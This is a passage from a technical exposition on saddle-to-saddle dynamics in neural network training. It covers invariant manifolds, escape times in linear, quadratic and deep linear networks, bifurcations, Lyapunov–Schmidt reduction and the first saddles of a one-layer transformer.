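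These manifolds connect the saddles. If a network is at a saddle with effective width one and a displacement of its weights breaks exactly one of the relations, the effective width becomes two, and the remaining relations hold for the rest of training. The loss falls until the weights approach a critical point of a network with two units. In the full network this is usually another saddle, and the next escape can raise the effective width to three. At each step, the weights lose some of the symmetry between units.

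However, the theorem only covers weights exactly on a manifold. Directions that stay on the manifold are tangential, and directions that lead off it are transverse. A random start is displaced slightly in every transverse direction, and nothing described so far prevents these displacements from all growing at once, which would make the network skip the intermediate saddles. For training to follow the chain, one direction or one unit must grow well before the rest. Zhang and colleagues identified two ways this can happen.

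### Layers that are linear in their weights

The simplest case is a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear step between them. Its output is Wx, where W = Σ vᵢuᵢᵀ and both uᵢ and vᵢ are vectors. With squared-error loss, gradient flow gives

dvᵢ/dt = (Σ_yx − WΣ_xx)uᵢ

duᵢ/dt = (Σ_yx − WΣ_xx)ᵀvᵢ

where Σ_yx is the matrix of correlations between targets and inputs, and Σ_xx is that of the inputs with each other. If the weights start at size ε, W is of order ε² and the terms that contain it hardly matter at first. What remains is a linear system whose growth rates are the singular values s₁, s₂, … of Σ_yx. The direction with the largest singular value grows fastest.

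All units obey the same linear equations, so every unit's weights turn towards the same pair of singular vectors, one for u and one for v. The units then differ only by a scalar factor, so the network is close to an invariant manifold with effective width one, however many units it has. As at any saddle with two unequal growth rates, the slower direction is still small, about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁), when the faster one reaches order one. If the two largest singular values are equal, their directions grow together.

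Once the network has learned a direction, the error no longer contains that direction's part of the correlation. The largest singular value of the remainder sets the growth rate for the next escape. Zhang and colleagues tested this on pairs of MNIST handwritten digits, using linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units. For the digits 0 and 1, the singular values governing the first and second plateaus of the linear network are 4.20 and 3.90. For 3 and 5, which are harder to tell apart, they are 4.62 and 1.38. The first plateau should therefore last about as long for both pairs, and the second should last much longer for 3 and 5. The measured loss curves roughly agree, and a second large singular value appears in the first-layer weights when the loss drops a second time.

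### Layers that are quadratic in their weights

Linear self-attention is attention without the softmax. Within each head, the query weights multiply the key weights, so what the head computes is quadratic in its input weights. Growth near the origin is then no longer exponential. A simple equation with the same behaviour is

dv/dt = v²

Dividing by v² shows that 1/v falls at a constant rate of one, so

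v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t)

Under the quadratic equation, a weight that starts at 0.01 reaches 1 at time 99 and would become infinite at time 100. A weight that starts at 0.008 is only 0.038 at time 99 and would become infinite at time 125. If both weights grew exponentially at the same rate, the smaller weight would reach 0.8 when the larger one reached 1. In the quadratic equation, the larger weight also has a larger relative growth rate, so the ratio between the two weights grows from 1.25 at the start to about 26 at time 99.

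The gap also widens as the starting weights shrink. If they are 0.001 and 0.0008, the smaller one has reached only 0.004 when the larger one reaches 1. For a fixed ratio between the starting weights, the smaller weight is still of order ε at that point. The gap is much smaller when the starting weights are nearly equal. If they are 0.01 and 0.0099, the smaller one has reached 0.50 when the larger one reaches 1.

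For the actual quadratic layer, with one output, the early equations are

dvᵢ/dt = uᵢᵀΣuᵢ, duᵢ/dt = 2vᵢΣuᵢ

where Σ is now a symmetric matrix that combines the targets with quadratic or cubic features of the inputs. If uᵢ lies along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s and has √2 times the length of vᵢ, these reduce to dv/dt = 2sv². The data therefore influence the waiting time through s. For general starting weights, the solution of Zhang and colleagues shows that the unit that escapes first is the one with the shortest overall waiting time, which depends on its size and on how well it lines up with the eigenvectors. "The largest starting weights" is a convenient shorthand for this.

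By the time one unit has reached order one, the others are still of order ε, so the network is close to an invariant manifold on which only one unit has nonzero weights. After the network has approached the next saddle, one of the remaining units grows by the same process. The directions inside the growing unit also separate. If s₁ is the leading eigenvalue, a component with eigenvalue s₂ reaches a size of about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁), as in the linear case. In these layers, the starting weights mainly determine which unit grows, while the data mainly determine the direction it grows in.

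### Width, data and starting weights

These two mechanisms give different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues tested on linear networks and on linear self-attention. The attention model had to solve regression problems from examples in its input, each pairing a vector with its product with a hidden weight vector. After the examples came a new vector, and the model predicted its product with the same weight vector.

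Adding units made little difference to the linear networks, provided there were enough to learn every direction. In linear self-attention, adding heads shortened the plateaus. The equation dv/dt = v² gives an idea of the size of this effect. Among 10 draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, the two largest are on average 0.0154 and 0.0100. Weights that start at these values take off at times 65 and 100. Among 100 draws, the two largest are on average 0.0251 and 0.0215, and the corresponding times are 40 and 47. The interval shrinks from 35 to 7 because the largest values in a larger sample are closer together.

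Zhang and colleagues varied the data by giving the correlations three singular values that are proportional to n^(−κ), for n = 1, 2 and 3, and sum to one. With κ = 1 they are 0.545, 0.273 and 0.182, and with κ = 0 all three are ⅓. For a linear network with uncorrelated inputs and aligned starting weights, Saxe and colleagues' formula gives the time at which each direction is half learned. With ε = 0.001, these times are 12.1, 22.9 and 33.3 for κ = 1, but 19.1 for all three directions when κ = 0.

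In the simulations too, linear networks with equal singular values had only the initial plateau, after which the effective width went directly from zero to its final value. In linear self-attention, equal singular values shortened the later plateaus but did not remove them, because the heads still started from different weights. This difference in response to the same change in the data is the clearest evidence for two separate mechanisms.

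Larger random starting weights shorten the plateaus. With starting weights of intermediate size, the plateaus were faint, but the networks still learned solutions roughly in order from simpler to more complex. A smooth loss curve therefore does not rule out learning in stages.

The position of the starting weights relative to the invariant manifolds mattered as well as their size. Zhang and colleagues started linear networks from large low-rank weights plus a small random perturbation, which put them far from any saddle but close to an invariant manifold. The loss fell exponentially at first, without an initial plateau, and then plateaued as training approached later saddles. When the starting rank equalled the rank the task required, the loss simply fell fast, even though the network ended with the same kind of low-rank weights as networks that start from small weights. Researchers often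 take an exponential fall in the loss as a sign of the lazy regime, but here the loss fell exponentially outside that regime.

### Networks that depart from the pattern

Training follows the chain only if the weights start near an invariant manifold with fewer effective units than the task needs, and each escape stays close to a manifold with only a few more. Large random weights generally fail the first condition, because they satisfy none of the relations even approximately. A network that needs only one unit to fit any target also fails it. An example is a linear network with a single output, whose only plateau is at the origin.

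Networks of tanh units can fail the second. Near zero, tanh(z) is almost equal to z, so the early dynamics resemble those of a linear network and the weight vectors line up. But units with proportional weights do not stay equivalent once the weights are large. If one unit receives the input 1 and another, with doubled weights, receives 2, their outputs are 0.76 and 0.96, which are not in the same proportion. Weights that lie along one line are therefore not on an invariant manifold with effective width one, and nothing keeps the network close to the one-unit saddle. In the simulations of Zhang and colleagues, tanh networks developed rank-one weights, but the theory could not predict their behavior after the first drop in the loss. Networks with the activation z·tanh(z), whose leading term is quadratic, followed the chain.

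This is consistent with the plateaus that Saad and Solla, and Fukumizu and Amari, found with S-shaped activations. Those plateaus involve units with equal weights, and gradient flow preserves that equality for any activation. Saad and Solla fixed all the output weights at one, and with that restriction the student's units became nearly equal before they specialised. Fukumizu and Amari started their plateau simulation with the weights close to the embedded critical point. The saddles exist in tanh networks too, but when both layers start with small random weights, there is no general reason for training to come near them.

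Standard attention heads also fall outside the two cases. When the query and key weights are zero, softmax still produces a plain average, so the head does not compute zero, and its value weights can start learning from that average at once. The one-layer transformer of Chen and colleagues is easier to classify because, as long as its attention is a plain average, the embedding matrix and the output projection form a linear network in which each hidden dimension is a unit. Its effective width is then the number of embedding directions it uses.

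The results on embedded critical points and invariant manifolds hold for deep networks, but the analysis of which direction or unit grows first covers only two layers of weights. In simulations, deep linear and ReLU networks also learned in stages. Zhang and colleagues compared four-layer networks with and without skip connections, which carry signals past one or more layers, like the residual connections in a transformer. Networks that could bypass more layers learned faster, because the weights in the bypassed layers could stay near zero while the others grew. A transformer might therefore become more complex by using more layers as well as more units, but the theory does not yet predict which happens first.

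It is also unknown whether the four constructions cover all critical points, so a plateau in a loss curve does not prove that the network is computing a function that a narrower network could compute.

### A chain that mathematicians can follow to the end

Even in linear networks, predicting the whole sequence of saddles is difficult. With D distinct directions to learn, there are D!/(r!(D − r)!) solutions of effective width r at which the gradient vanishes, and the singular values at the origin do not always determine which of them training visits. Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, solved this problem for a simpler architecture. In a diagonal linear network, each input component xᵢ has its own two weights, uᵢ and vᵢ, and the output is the sum of uᵢvᵢxᵢ. This is linear regression with coefficients βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, except that training updates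 uᵢ and vᵢ instead of updating βᵢ directly.

They start every uᵢ at √2·α and every vᵢ at zero. Let Gᵢ be minus the slope of the loss with respect to βᵢ, accumulated over time. Gradient flow then gives

βᵢ = α²·sinh(2Gᵢ)

For small α, the coefficient βᵢ stays negligible until Gᵢ comes close to ln(1/α) or −ln(1/α). With α = 0.001, these thresholds are ±6.9, and |βᵢ| is only 0.0005 when Gᵢ is halfway to either one. The next coefficient to become active is the one whose accumulated slope reaches a threshold first. Because this total includes the slope during all the earlier plateaus, the slopes at the current saddle are not enough to predict which coefficient it will be.

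Pesme and Flammarion prove that, as α tends to zero and with time measured in units of ln(1/α), the coefficients jump from one saddle to the next and stay constant between jumps. At each saddle, the coefficients minimise the loss among all vectors with zeros in the same places. They end at the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. A recursive algorithm gives every saddle and jump time. The only assumption about the data is a technical condition that almost all continuously distributed inputs satisfy.

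In their two-dimensional example, the loss is lowest at (−0.2, 2), and there are saddles at (0, 0), (0.2, 0) and (0, 1.6). The loss

¼[(β₁ + 0.2)² + 0.4(β₁ + 0.2)(β₂ − 2) + 0.1(β₂ − 2)²]

has this structure and leads to the following sequence, with times in multiples of ln(1/α):

| Coefficients | Loss | Time of departure |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.070 | 10.0 |
| (0.2, 0) | 0.060 | 13.3 |
| (0, 1.6) | 0.006 | 46.7 |
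| (−0.2, 2) | 0 | none |

The first coefficient becomes active, switches off, and returns with the opposite sign. It cannot change sign directly because its accumulated slope must move from the positive threshold to the negative one, which takes 33.3 units of time. The number of active coefficients is 0, 1, 1 and then 2, and for other data it can decrease. Learning in stages therefore does not mean that each stage adds to the previous one.

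According to Zhang and colleagues, this is the only architecture for which anyone has proved the full saddle-to-saddle trajectory from a vanishingly small initialization without special assumptions such as aligned weights. The problem is tractable because an explicit formula gives each coefficient in terms of its own accumulated slope. Fully connected networks have no such formula, so the evidence for their complete chain comes from simulations and from results for individual stages.

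### Growth one neuron at a time

In *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, Kumar and Haupt (2025) analyse one of these stages in deep networks. They consider a saddle where some hidden neurons are active and all the others have zero incoming and outgoing weights. If training starts close enough to such a saddle, the weights stay near it for a long time. During that time, the near-zero weights remain small but settle into a direction.

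The direction depends on the residual, the part of the targets that the active neurons do not yet explain. Near the saddle, the network's output splits approximately into a part that does not involve the small weights and a part that is homogeneous in them, meaning that multiplying the small weights by c multiplies this part by a power of c. The small weights follow the gradient that increases the correlation between the homogeneous part and the residual. As at the origin, they approach a direction in which this correlation is stationary. This split generally requires a smooth activation function, which excludes the ordinary ReLU.

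In the limiting direction, the sizes of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are proportional, so if one set is zero the other is too. In experiments near the origin with squared ReLU and higher powers, typically only one neuron per layer kept non-zero weights. With ordinary ReLU, several neurons did, but their weight matrices had rank one and one neuron per layer would have been enough. These observations match the two mechanisms of Zhang and colleagues, in which either a single unit grows or several units grow along a common direction.

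Kumar and Haupt's theorem applies only before the weights leave the saddle. They could not prove what happens next, but in their experiments gradient descent then approached another saddle, and the neurons that had been inactive during the escape stayed inactive until it arrived.

They also turned the idea into a training algorithm, Neuron Pursuit. It starts with one neuron in each layer and trains this small network to convergence. It then adds a neuron with weights chosen according to the theory, trains the enlarged network, and repeats. Their experiments show that networks built this way can learn. This makes it more plausible that the theory describes ordinary training, but does not establish it.

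The time to escape a later saddle can scale differently from the time to escape the origin. In a three-layer network with the activation z², the output has degree seven in the weights, because the first-layer weights enter to the fourth power, the second-layer weights to the second and the third-layer weights to the first. Near a saddle where some neurons in each layer are already active, the leading terms in the small weights have only degree three. Small weights of size δ then grow at a rate of order δ², compared with δ⁶ at the origin, so the escape time scales as 1/δ instead of 1/δ⁵. For δ = 0.1, these times are 10 and 100,000, ignoring constant factors. Both are far longer than the ln(1/δ) needed to escape an ordinary saddle.

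## Degenerate critical points and bifurcations

The small weights of the three-layer network with activation z² escape the later saddle slowly because the Hessian has zero eigenvalues in their directions, so the cubic terms of the loss drive their growth.

To see what higher-order terms can do, let x be the displacement along a direction with a zero eigenvalue, and hold the other weights fixed. The loss along this line is

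L = L₀ + c₃x³ + c₄x⁴ + …

If c₃ is negative, the loss falls for positive x and rises for negative x. To leading order, gradient flow gives dx/dt = 3|c₃|x², so a positive displacement grows and a negative one shrinks back towards zero. At an ordinary saddle, displacements of both signs grow. If c₃ is zero, the sign of c₄ determines whether the loss falls or rises on both sides, as with x² − y⁴ and x² + y⁴ in the first section. Even if it rises, the critical point need not be a minimum, because the loss can fall along a curve while rising along the curve's tangent.

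### Three weights instead of two

A third weight turns the two-weight network into a degenerate example. Its loss is

L = ½(1 − abc)²

and gradient flow gives da/dt = bc(1 − abc), with matching equations for b and c. At the origin every second derivative is zero, so the Hessian has three zero eigenvalues. If all three weights start at ε, they stay equal, and near the origin

da/dt ≈ a²

This is the growth equation of the quadratic layers again, with the solution a = 1/(1/ε − t), so escape takes a time of about 1/ε. The times at which the product of the weights reaches ½ are:

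| Starting weight ε | Two weights | Three weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 9.1 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 99.1 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 999.1 |

At a learning rate of 0.001, three weights that start at 0.01 need about 99,000 steps. With two weights, each weight doubles every 0.69 units of time, but with three, a weight that starts at 0.01 takes 50 units to reach 0.02 and another 40 to reach 0.1. By then the loss has fallen by only 0.001, and the rest of the escape takes about nine units. The final drop is about as fast as with two weights, with the product rising from 0.1 to 0.9 in 2.0 units rather than 2.2.

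A badly placed start costs much more here than at an ordinary saddle. If a = b = 0.01 and c = −0.01, the weights approach the origin and never leave. With c = −0.0099 they do escape, because a² − c² is constant during training. Near the origin, c therefore obeys

dc/dt = c² + k

with k = 0.01² − 0.0099², or about 0.000002. The weight c creeps up to zero, crosses it, and takes off after about 2,100 units of time. In the two-weight network, the same 1% mismatch only lengthened the escape from 4.6 to 9.9.

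### Deep linear networks

With L weights in the product instead of three, the growth equation is da/dt ≈ a^(L−1) and the escape time is about 1/((L − 2)ε^(L−2)). For ε = 0.01, the escape time is about 5,000 for four weights and 333,000 for five.

Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, found the same scaling for linear networks of any width. If the random starting weights have size ε, the escape time is of order ln(1/ε) for two layers of weights and 1/ε^(L−2) for L layers when L is greater than two. They also calculated the fastest possible escape. Let s₁ be the largest singular value of the loss gradient with respect to the product of all the matrices, taken where that product is zero. For L > 2, the length of the weight vector on the fastest path is

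[s(L − 2)(T − t)]^(−1/(L−2)), where s = s₁/L^((L−2)/2)

and T is the time at which this formula becomes infinite. In the three-weight network, s₁ is 1 and the formula gives √3/(T − t). This is the length of a vector whose three entries are all 1/(T − t), so it agrees with the solution above.

Linearisation does not work at these saddles, so Jacot and colleagues instead approximated the loss by its Taylor polynomial of degree L. They proved that every sufficiently fast escape path of the true loss corresponds to exactly one escape path of the polynomial, and that the two stay close near the saddle. For L = 3, "sufficiently fast" means faster than half the maximum speed.

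From this, Jacot and colleagues derived a result about whole trajectories. If s₁ belongs to only one pair of singular vectors and ε tends to zero, the network leaves the origin along a path that a network with one unit per layer could follow, and it approaches a saddle of rank one. They proved that this happens with probability one for networks with up to three layers, but only with probability at least ½ for deeper networks, because the weights might get stuck at the origin or at a saddle connected to it. They conjecture that the probability is one at every depth and that training then visits saddles of increasing rank. Experiments support this. In one, a four-layer network fitted a rank-three matrix, and its loss had three plateaus.

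There are two obstacles to a proof for the later saddles. First, the weights might approach the rank-one saddle along an exceptional direction from which they do not escape in the usual way. Second, for L > 2, the Hessian at that saddle is positive in some directions that a one-unit network could use, while the escape direction is among those with zero eigenvalues.

This analysis is relevant beyond the limit in which a fixed network's starting weights shrink to zero. Jacot and colleagues let the variance of the starting weights depend on the width w. When the variance shrinks faster than 1/w, wider networks start closer to a saddle, while the nearest global minimum stays at a distance of order one. When it shrinks more slowly, they start closer to a global minimum and far from any saddle. In experiments with widths of 10, 100 and 1,000, plateaus grew longer with width when the variance shrank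 faster than 1/w and disappeared when it shrank more slowly. At exactly 1/w, their length hardly changed between widths of 100 and 1,000.

Hang and colleagues compared two starting scales in language models. For a matrix with w inputs, the standard scale has a variance of about 1/w and the small scale has a variance of about 1/w². By this rule, the standard scale lies on the boundary and the small scale lies in the regime with long plateaus. The theorem covers only linear networks, but this matches where Hang and colleagues saw the rows of the weight matrices align.

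### Zero eigenvalues that offer no way down

At the minimum a = b = 1 of the two-weight network, the Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0. Multiplying a by a positive number and dividing b by it leaves ab unchanged, so the minima form a curve, ab = 1, and the direction with eigenvalue zero is tangent to this curve. Moving along the curve keeps the loss at its minimum, so there is no plateau to escape here.

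Symmetry explains the zero Hessian eigenvalues in this case but not at the degenerate saddle. The three-weight network has two independent rescalings that leave abc unchanged. At the minimum (1, 1, 1), the Hessian has eigenvalues 3, 0 and 0, and the rescalings account for both zeros. At the origin, all three eigenvalues are zero, and the rescalings account for none of them because rescaling a zero weight does not change it.

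*Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) applies this distinction to larger networks. At a critical point, every direction tangent to a continuous symmetry has a zero eigenvalue. Directions that lead away from the symmetric copies can have zero eigenvalues too. One example is a three-layer ReLU network with 12 weights that must separate two clusters of points. At a family of global minima, eight of the 12 eigenvalues are zero. Four come from rescaling the weights on either side of a ReLU unit, and two from adding the same amount to both logits, which does not change the softmax. The remaining two belong to middle-layer weights that can vary over a range without affecting the output.

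Symmetries can account for a much smaller share of the zero eigenvalues. For a three-layer regression network with ten inputs and 231 weights, Arjevani finds at least 120 zero eigenvalues at a family of global minima, and 100 of these have no corresponding continuous symmetry of the weights. Because these points are minima, none of the 120 directions lowers the loss. A zero eigenvalue without a matching symmetry may therefore indicate a way to escape a critical point, but it does not guarantee one.

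The one-layer transformer also has harmless zero eigenvalues of this sort. Adding the same constant to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, which gives at least m zero eigenvalues at every setting of the weights, where m is the dimension of the hidden space. Replacing W_Q by W_Q·A and W_K by W_K·(A⁻¹)ᵀ, for any invertible matrix A, leaves all attention scores unchanged and gives more zero eigenvalues when the query and key weights are non-zero. When both are zero, the replacement leaves them at zero, so this symmetry cannot explain any zero eigenvalues in the query and key directions.

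### The effect of a small linear term

Exact degeneracy is fragile, because a small change in the data or the architecture usually adds a linear term to the growth equation. The simplest example is

dx/dt = δx + x²

where δ is now a fixed growth rate. If x starts at a positive value x₀, it becomes infinite at the time

T = (1/δ)·ln(1 + δ/x₀)

In a real network other terms stop the growth before then, so T is an estimate of when the plateau ends. For x₀ = 0.001 it takes these values:

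| Linear coefficient δ | Blow-up time |
|---|---|
| −0.01 | never |
| −0.0005 | 1,386 |
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 953 |
| 0.01 | 240 |
| 0.1 | 46 |

The linear term is larger than the quadratic one while x is smaller than δ. With δ = 0.01, the displacement first grows almost exponentially and takes 171 units of time to reach 0.01. The quadratic term is larger from then on, and the escape takes another 69 units. With δ = 0.0001, the displacement starts larger than δ, so the linear term makes little difference. How much a small asymmetry shortens a plateau therefore depends on its size relative to the starting displacement.

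### Bifurcations

The negative values of δ in the table behave differently from the positive ones because the landscape is different. The equation dx/dt = δx + x² has two critical points, 0 and −δ. When δ is negative, 0 is a minimum and −δ is the top of a barrier to its right. A start at 0.001 is to the left of the barrier's top for δ = −0.01 and just to the right of it for δ = −0.0005. As δ increases through zero, the two critical points meet, then 0 becomes unstable and −δ becomes the minimum.

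A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of critical points as a parameter varies. The exchange just described is a transcritical bifurcation, and dx/dt = δx + x² is its normal form, the simplest equation that shows the behaviour.

Many problems are unchanged when x becomes −x, which rules out the x² term. The normal form is then usually that of a pitchfork bifurcation,

dx/dt = μx − x³

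which is gradient flow on the loss −½μx² + ¼x⁴. For negative μ, the only critical point is a minimum at zero. For positive μ, zero is unstable and there are two new minima, at √μ and −√μ. With μ = 0.01 they are at 0.1 and −0.1. At μ = 0 exactly, the weights still approach zero, but x shrinks only as 1/√(2t) instead of exponentially. If the cubic term has the opposite sign, the two extra critical points exist for negative μ and are unstable.

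Real data rarely have an exact symmetry. A small constant h represents the imperfection:

dx/dt = h + μx − x³

With h = 0.001, zero is no longer a critical point for any μ. There is always one minimum on the positive side, which moves smoothly from near zero to near √μ as μ increases. The minimum on the negative side appears separately, together with an unstable point, when μ reaches 3(h/2)^(2/3) ≈ 0.019. If the weights start at exactly zero, the constant h moves them away from it, as a random displacement would. While x is small and μ is positive, x + h/μ grows exponentially, so h = 0.001 and μ = 1 have the same effect as starting at 0.001 on the symmetric landscape.

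A bifurcation is a change in the critical points from one loss landscape to another as a parameter varies, whereas an escape happens within one training run on one landscape. On the symmetric pitchfork landscape with μ = 0.01, a displacement of 0.001 grows until x² is half its final value after about 460 units of time. With μ = 0.04, this takes about 130. Both runs contain an escape, but μ stays fixed in each, so neither contains a bifurcation. The bifurcation at μ = 0 still explains why the wait grows so long on landscapes where μ is close to zero.

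### Two senses of symmetry breaking

When h = 0, the pitchfork equation is symmetric between positive and negative x, but for positive μ each minimum lies on one side of zero, so these solutions lack the equation's symmetry. When h is non-zero, the equation itself is asymmetric before training begins. Writers use the term "symmetry breaking" for both cases.

The three-token chain from the first section illustrates the difference. Tokens B and C both have frequency 0.2, so swapping them leaves the data unchanged. Gradient flow that starts with identical embeddings and output weights for B and C keeps them identical, but a bigram predictor has to tell the two tokens apart. Training from random weights must therefore break the symmetry in the weights, while the data stay symmetric. Changing the frequencies to 0.21 and 0.19 breaks the symmetry in the data.

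Arjevani distinguishes the same two types of symmetry breaking for Hessians. In the first, a change to the architecture or the data turns a symmetric problem into the one of interest. In the second, the problem stays fixed and the optimiser reaches weights with less symmetry than the problem has. Most of the detailed results concern the first type. In one example, a network classifies points from 15 clusters with randomly placed centres. In a nearby problem where the centres are mutually perpendicular, one eigenvalue appears 14 times. Moving the centres to their random positions splits it into 14 separate large eigenvalues. This explains an earlier observation that the number of large eigenvalues grows with the number of classes.

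These results describe the Hessian at given weights and do not follow a training trajectory. They are relevant to plateaus because the same kind of splitting can turn a repeated zero eigenvalue into small non-zero eigenvalues and so provide the linear coefficient δ.

### Lyapunov–Schmidt reduction

Normal forms have one variable and networks have many. Lyapunov–Schmidt reduction connects the two by eliminating every direction in which the Hessian is non-zero. Consider the loss

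L(x, y) = −½μx² + ¼x⁴ + x²y + ½y²

The origin is a critical point for every μ. The Hessian there has eigenvalues −μ and 1, so the origin is degenerate at μ = 0, where we carry out the reduction.

**Split the directions.** At μ = 0, the Hessian sends every displacement along x to zero, so the x-axis is its kernel. It maps displacements along y to non-zero multiples of themselves, so the y-axis is its range. A critical point must satisfy one equation for each:

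kernel: −μx + x³ + 2xy = 0

range: x² + y = 0

Solving the range equation gives y = −x². In general there is no such formula, but because the Hessian is invertible on the range, the implicit function theorem guarantees a unique small solution for y near the degenerate point.

**Study what is left.** Substituting y = −x² into the kernel equation gives

−x(μ + x²) = 0

Its solutions are x = 0 and, for negative μ, x = ±√(−μ). Each corresponds to exactly one critical point of the full loss near the origin. Substituting y = −x² into the loss gives the reduced loss, −½μx² − ¼x⁴. The bifurcation at μ = 0 is a pitchfork.

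At μ = 0, the origin is a saddle, because the loss is −¼x⁴ along the curve y = −x² and ¼x⁴ along the x-axis. Simply setting y to zero gives a different result, because it leaves only the x-axis, where the origin looks like a minimum. At x = 0.1, the loss is −0.000025 on the curve and 0.000025 on the axis.

For a general loss with a single zero eigenvalue, the reduced fourth derivative is the fourth derivative along the kernel minus a correction. The correction is three times a sum over the range directions. Each term in the sum is the square of the loss's third derivative, taken twice along the kernel and once along that range direction, divided by the Hessian eigenvalue in that direction. In the example, this gives 6 − 3·2²/1 = −6, which is the fourth derivative of −¼x⁴. The correction is largest when another eigenvalue is close to zero.

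The reduction finds critical points but does not by itself describe motion. In this example, if μ = 0 and training starts at (0.01, 0), x at first shrinks slightly, while y settles close to −x² within a few units of time. From then on dx/dt is approximately x³, so escape takes about 1/(2·0.01²) = 5,000 units. If several eigenvalues are zero, the reduction leaves one equation for each.

### Bifurcations in the landscapes of neural networks

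*The Non-Linearity Perturbation Threshold* (Alexander, 2026) used this method to study how a network's landscape changes as its units become nonlinear. The network has one hidden layer of m units and d inputs, and only the first-layer weights vary. Each unit applies (1 − λ)z + λ·tanh(z), so it is linear at λ = 0 and an ordinary tanh unit at λ = 1.

At λ = 0, the output depends on only one weighted sum of the units' weight vectors, so (m − 1)d eigenvalues are zero. With ten units and five inputs, that is 45 out of 50. A penalty on the squared size of the weights raises all 45 to the strength of the penalty, 0.004 in the experiments. Alexander gave computer-checked proofs of the count and the penalty's effect. As λ increases, the nonlinearity lowers the smallest eigenvalue, which crosses zero at λ ≈ 0.72, and the critical point that began as the minimum becomes a saddle. Wider networks spread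 the output over more units, so each unit has smaller weights and tanh acts almost like a linear function. In the computations, the eigenvalue crossed zero for widths up to 15 but not for widths of 20 or more.

The crossing is well supported, but the type of bifurcation is less certain. Alexander classifies it as close to a pitchfork whose new branches are minima. The quadratic coefficient of the reduced equation is indeed small (−0.0028), because tanh has no curvature at zero. But the formula for the cubic coefficient uses only the fourth derivative of the loss along the kernel (0.622) and omits the correction from the range equation. The next eigenvalue at the crossing is only about 0.0006, so a mixed third derivative of 0.011 in that direction would cancel the whole cubic coefficient. For widths of 3, 5 and 8, the computed solution jumped to a different minimum soon after the crossing.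 Alexander takes this as evidence for the pitchfork, but a negative cubic coefficient could also produce a jump.

All of these computations follow critical points as the loss landscape changes. Alexander discusses training only in terms of the reduced gradient flow, whose convergence slows to a rate of 1/√t at the bifurcation.

Another method detects new branches without computing them. The degree of a gradient in a region is the number of critical points with an even number of negative Hessian eigenvalues minus the number with an odd number. Deforming the landscape can change the degree only if a critical point crosses the region's boundary. In the pitchfork, one minimum becomes two minima and a maximum, so the degree is 1 before and after. If the known critical point changes sign, others must therefore have appeared nearby. The equivariant degree keeps a separate count for each type of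 symmetry, so it also indicates what symmetry the new points have.

In *Nonlinear Dynamics in Optimization Landscape of Shallow Neural Networks*, Liu (2025) applied this to a student network that imitates a teacher of the same size. Both networks have at least four leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative inputs by 1 − α, so they are linear at α = 0 and ordinary ReLU units at α = 1. Liu concludes that no branch of critical points leaves the global minimum for any α between 0 and 1.

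A shorter argument confirms this. Because the loss at the minimum is zero, the Hessian there can have a zero eigenvalue only if some displacement leaves the output unchanged to first order for every input. No such displacement exists when α is not zero, because the units have their kinks in different places and their changes cannot cancel for every input. The same argument rules out the further branches that Liu reports at larger α, which come from a Hessian formula that does not match the stated loss for general α. The result concerns only the neighbourhood of the global minimum, so it does not exclude saddles elsewhere that could cause plateaus.

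The method also works when the critical points are degenerate. In *A General Topological Symmetry Index for Critical Orbits*, Liu (2026) proves that, for a smooth enough loss with no critical points on a region's boundary, a non-zero count in the region means it contains a critical point with at least the corresponding symmetry. One example is a toy transformer with one layer, one attention head and five 3 × 3 weight matrices, whose task is to reproduce a fixed input. Its residual connections carry the input to the output, so the loss is zero whenever the key, output and feed-forward matrices are zero, regardless of the query and value matrices.

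Liu adds a penalty designed to keep only some of these solutions as critical points. In the region of weight space Liu examines, each remaining critical point has a Hessian with four zero eigenvalues, and this count identifies two symmetry types. The zeros come partly from the penalty, which is constant on small patches of weight space, so they are not evidence that transformers trained on ordinary data have the same degeneracy. The method also requires a compact symmetry group, which excludes the exchange of an invertible matrix A between the query and key weights. The theorem shows that critical points exist, but not whether training from small weights comes near them.

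## The first two saddle points of a one-layer transformer

In the one-layer transformer of Chen and colleagues, we can calculate which critical points training approaches from small weights and how long it stays near the first two. Training begins near the first saddle point, the origin, where the model gives every token the same probability. It then approaches the second, where the model is a unigram predictor. Training leaves the origin because the embeddings and output weights grow, and it leaves the second saddle point because the query and key weights grow.

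### The data and the weights

The training sequences come from the Markov chain of the first section, whose transition matrix is

P = λI + (1 − λ)1πᵀ

The entry Pᵢⱼ is the probability that token j follows token i. The parameter λ is the probability that the chain repeats the current token instead of drawing one afresh, I is the identity matrix, 1 is a column vector of d ones, and π is the column vector of token frequencies. In the simplest version, one token is frequent and the other d − 1 are equally rare.

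The running example still has tokens A, B and C with frequencies 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but now λ = 0.8. After A, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.92, 0.04 and 0.04. After B, they are 0.12, 0.84 and 0.04. The uniform and unigram losses are still 1.099 and 0.950, but the bigram loss falls to 0.412.

The four weight matrices affect the output only through two d × d matrices:

M = W₀W₁

Φ = W₀W_QW_KᵀW₀ᵀ

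If the model attended only to token i, the logit of token j would be Mᵢⱼ. The attention score of token j is Φᵢⱼ when the last token is i. In a very long context each token appears with its overall frequency, so the total attention to token j is

aᵢⱼ = πⱼ·exp(Φᵢⱼ) / Σₖ πₖ·exp(Φᵢₖ)

Let aᵢ be the row of these attention weights for last token i. The logits are aᵢM, and a softmax turns them into a row of predicted probabilities, p̂ᵢ. The correct probabilities are Pᵢ, row i of P.

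Training depends on the slopes of the loss with respect to M and Φ, which form the matrices G_M and G_Φ:

G_M = −Σᵢ πᵢ·aᵢᵀ(Pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)

G_Φ = −Σᵢ πᵢ·eᵢ(Pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)MᵀV(aᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a column with a one in position i and zeros elsewhere. V(p) is the covariance matrix of a random draw with probabilities p, with pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on the diagonal and −pᵢpⱼ elsewhere. Both slopes contain the prediction error Pᵢ − p̂ᵢ. The chain rule then gives the four flow equations:

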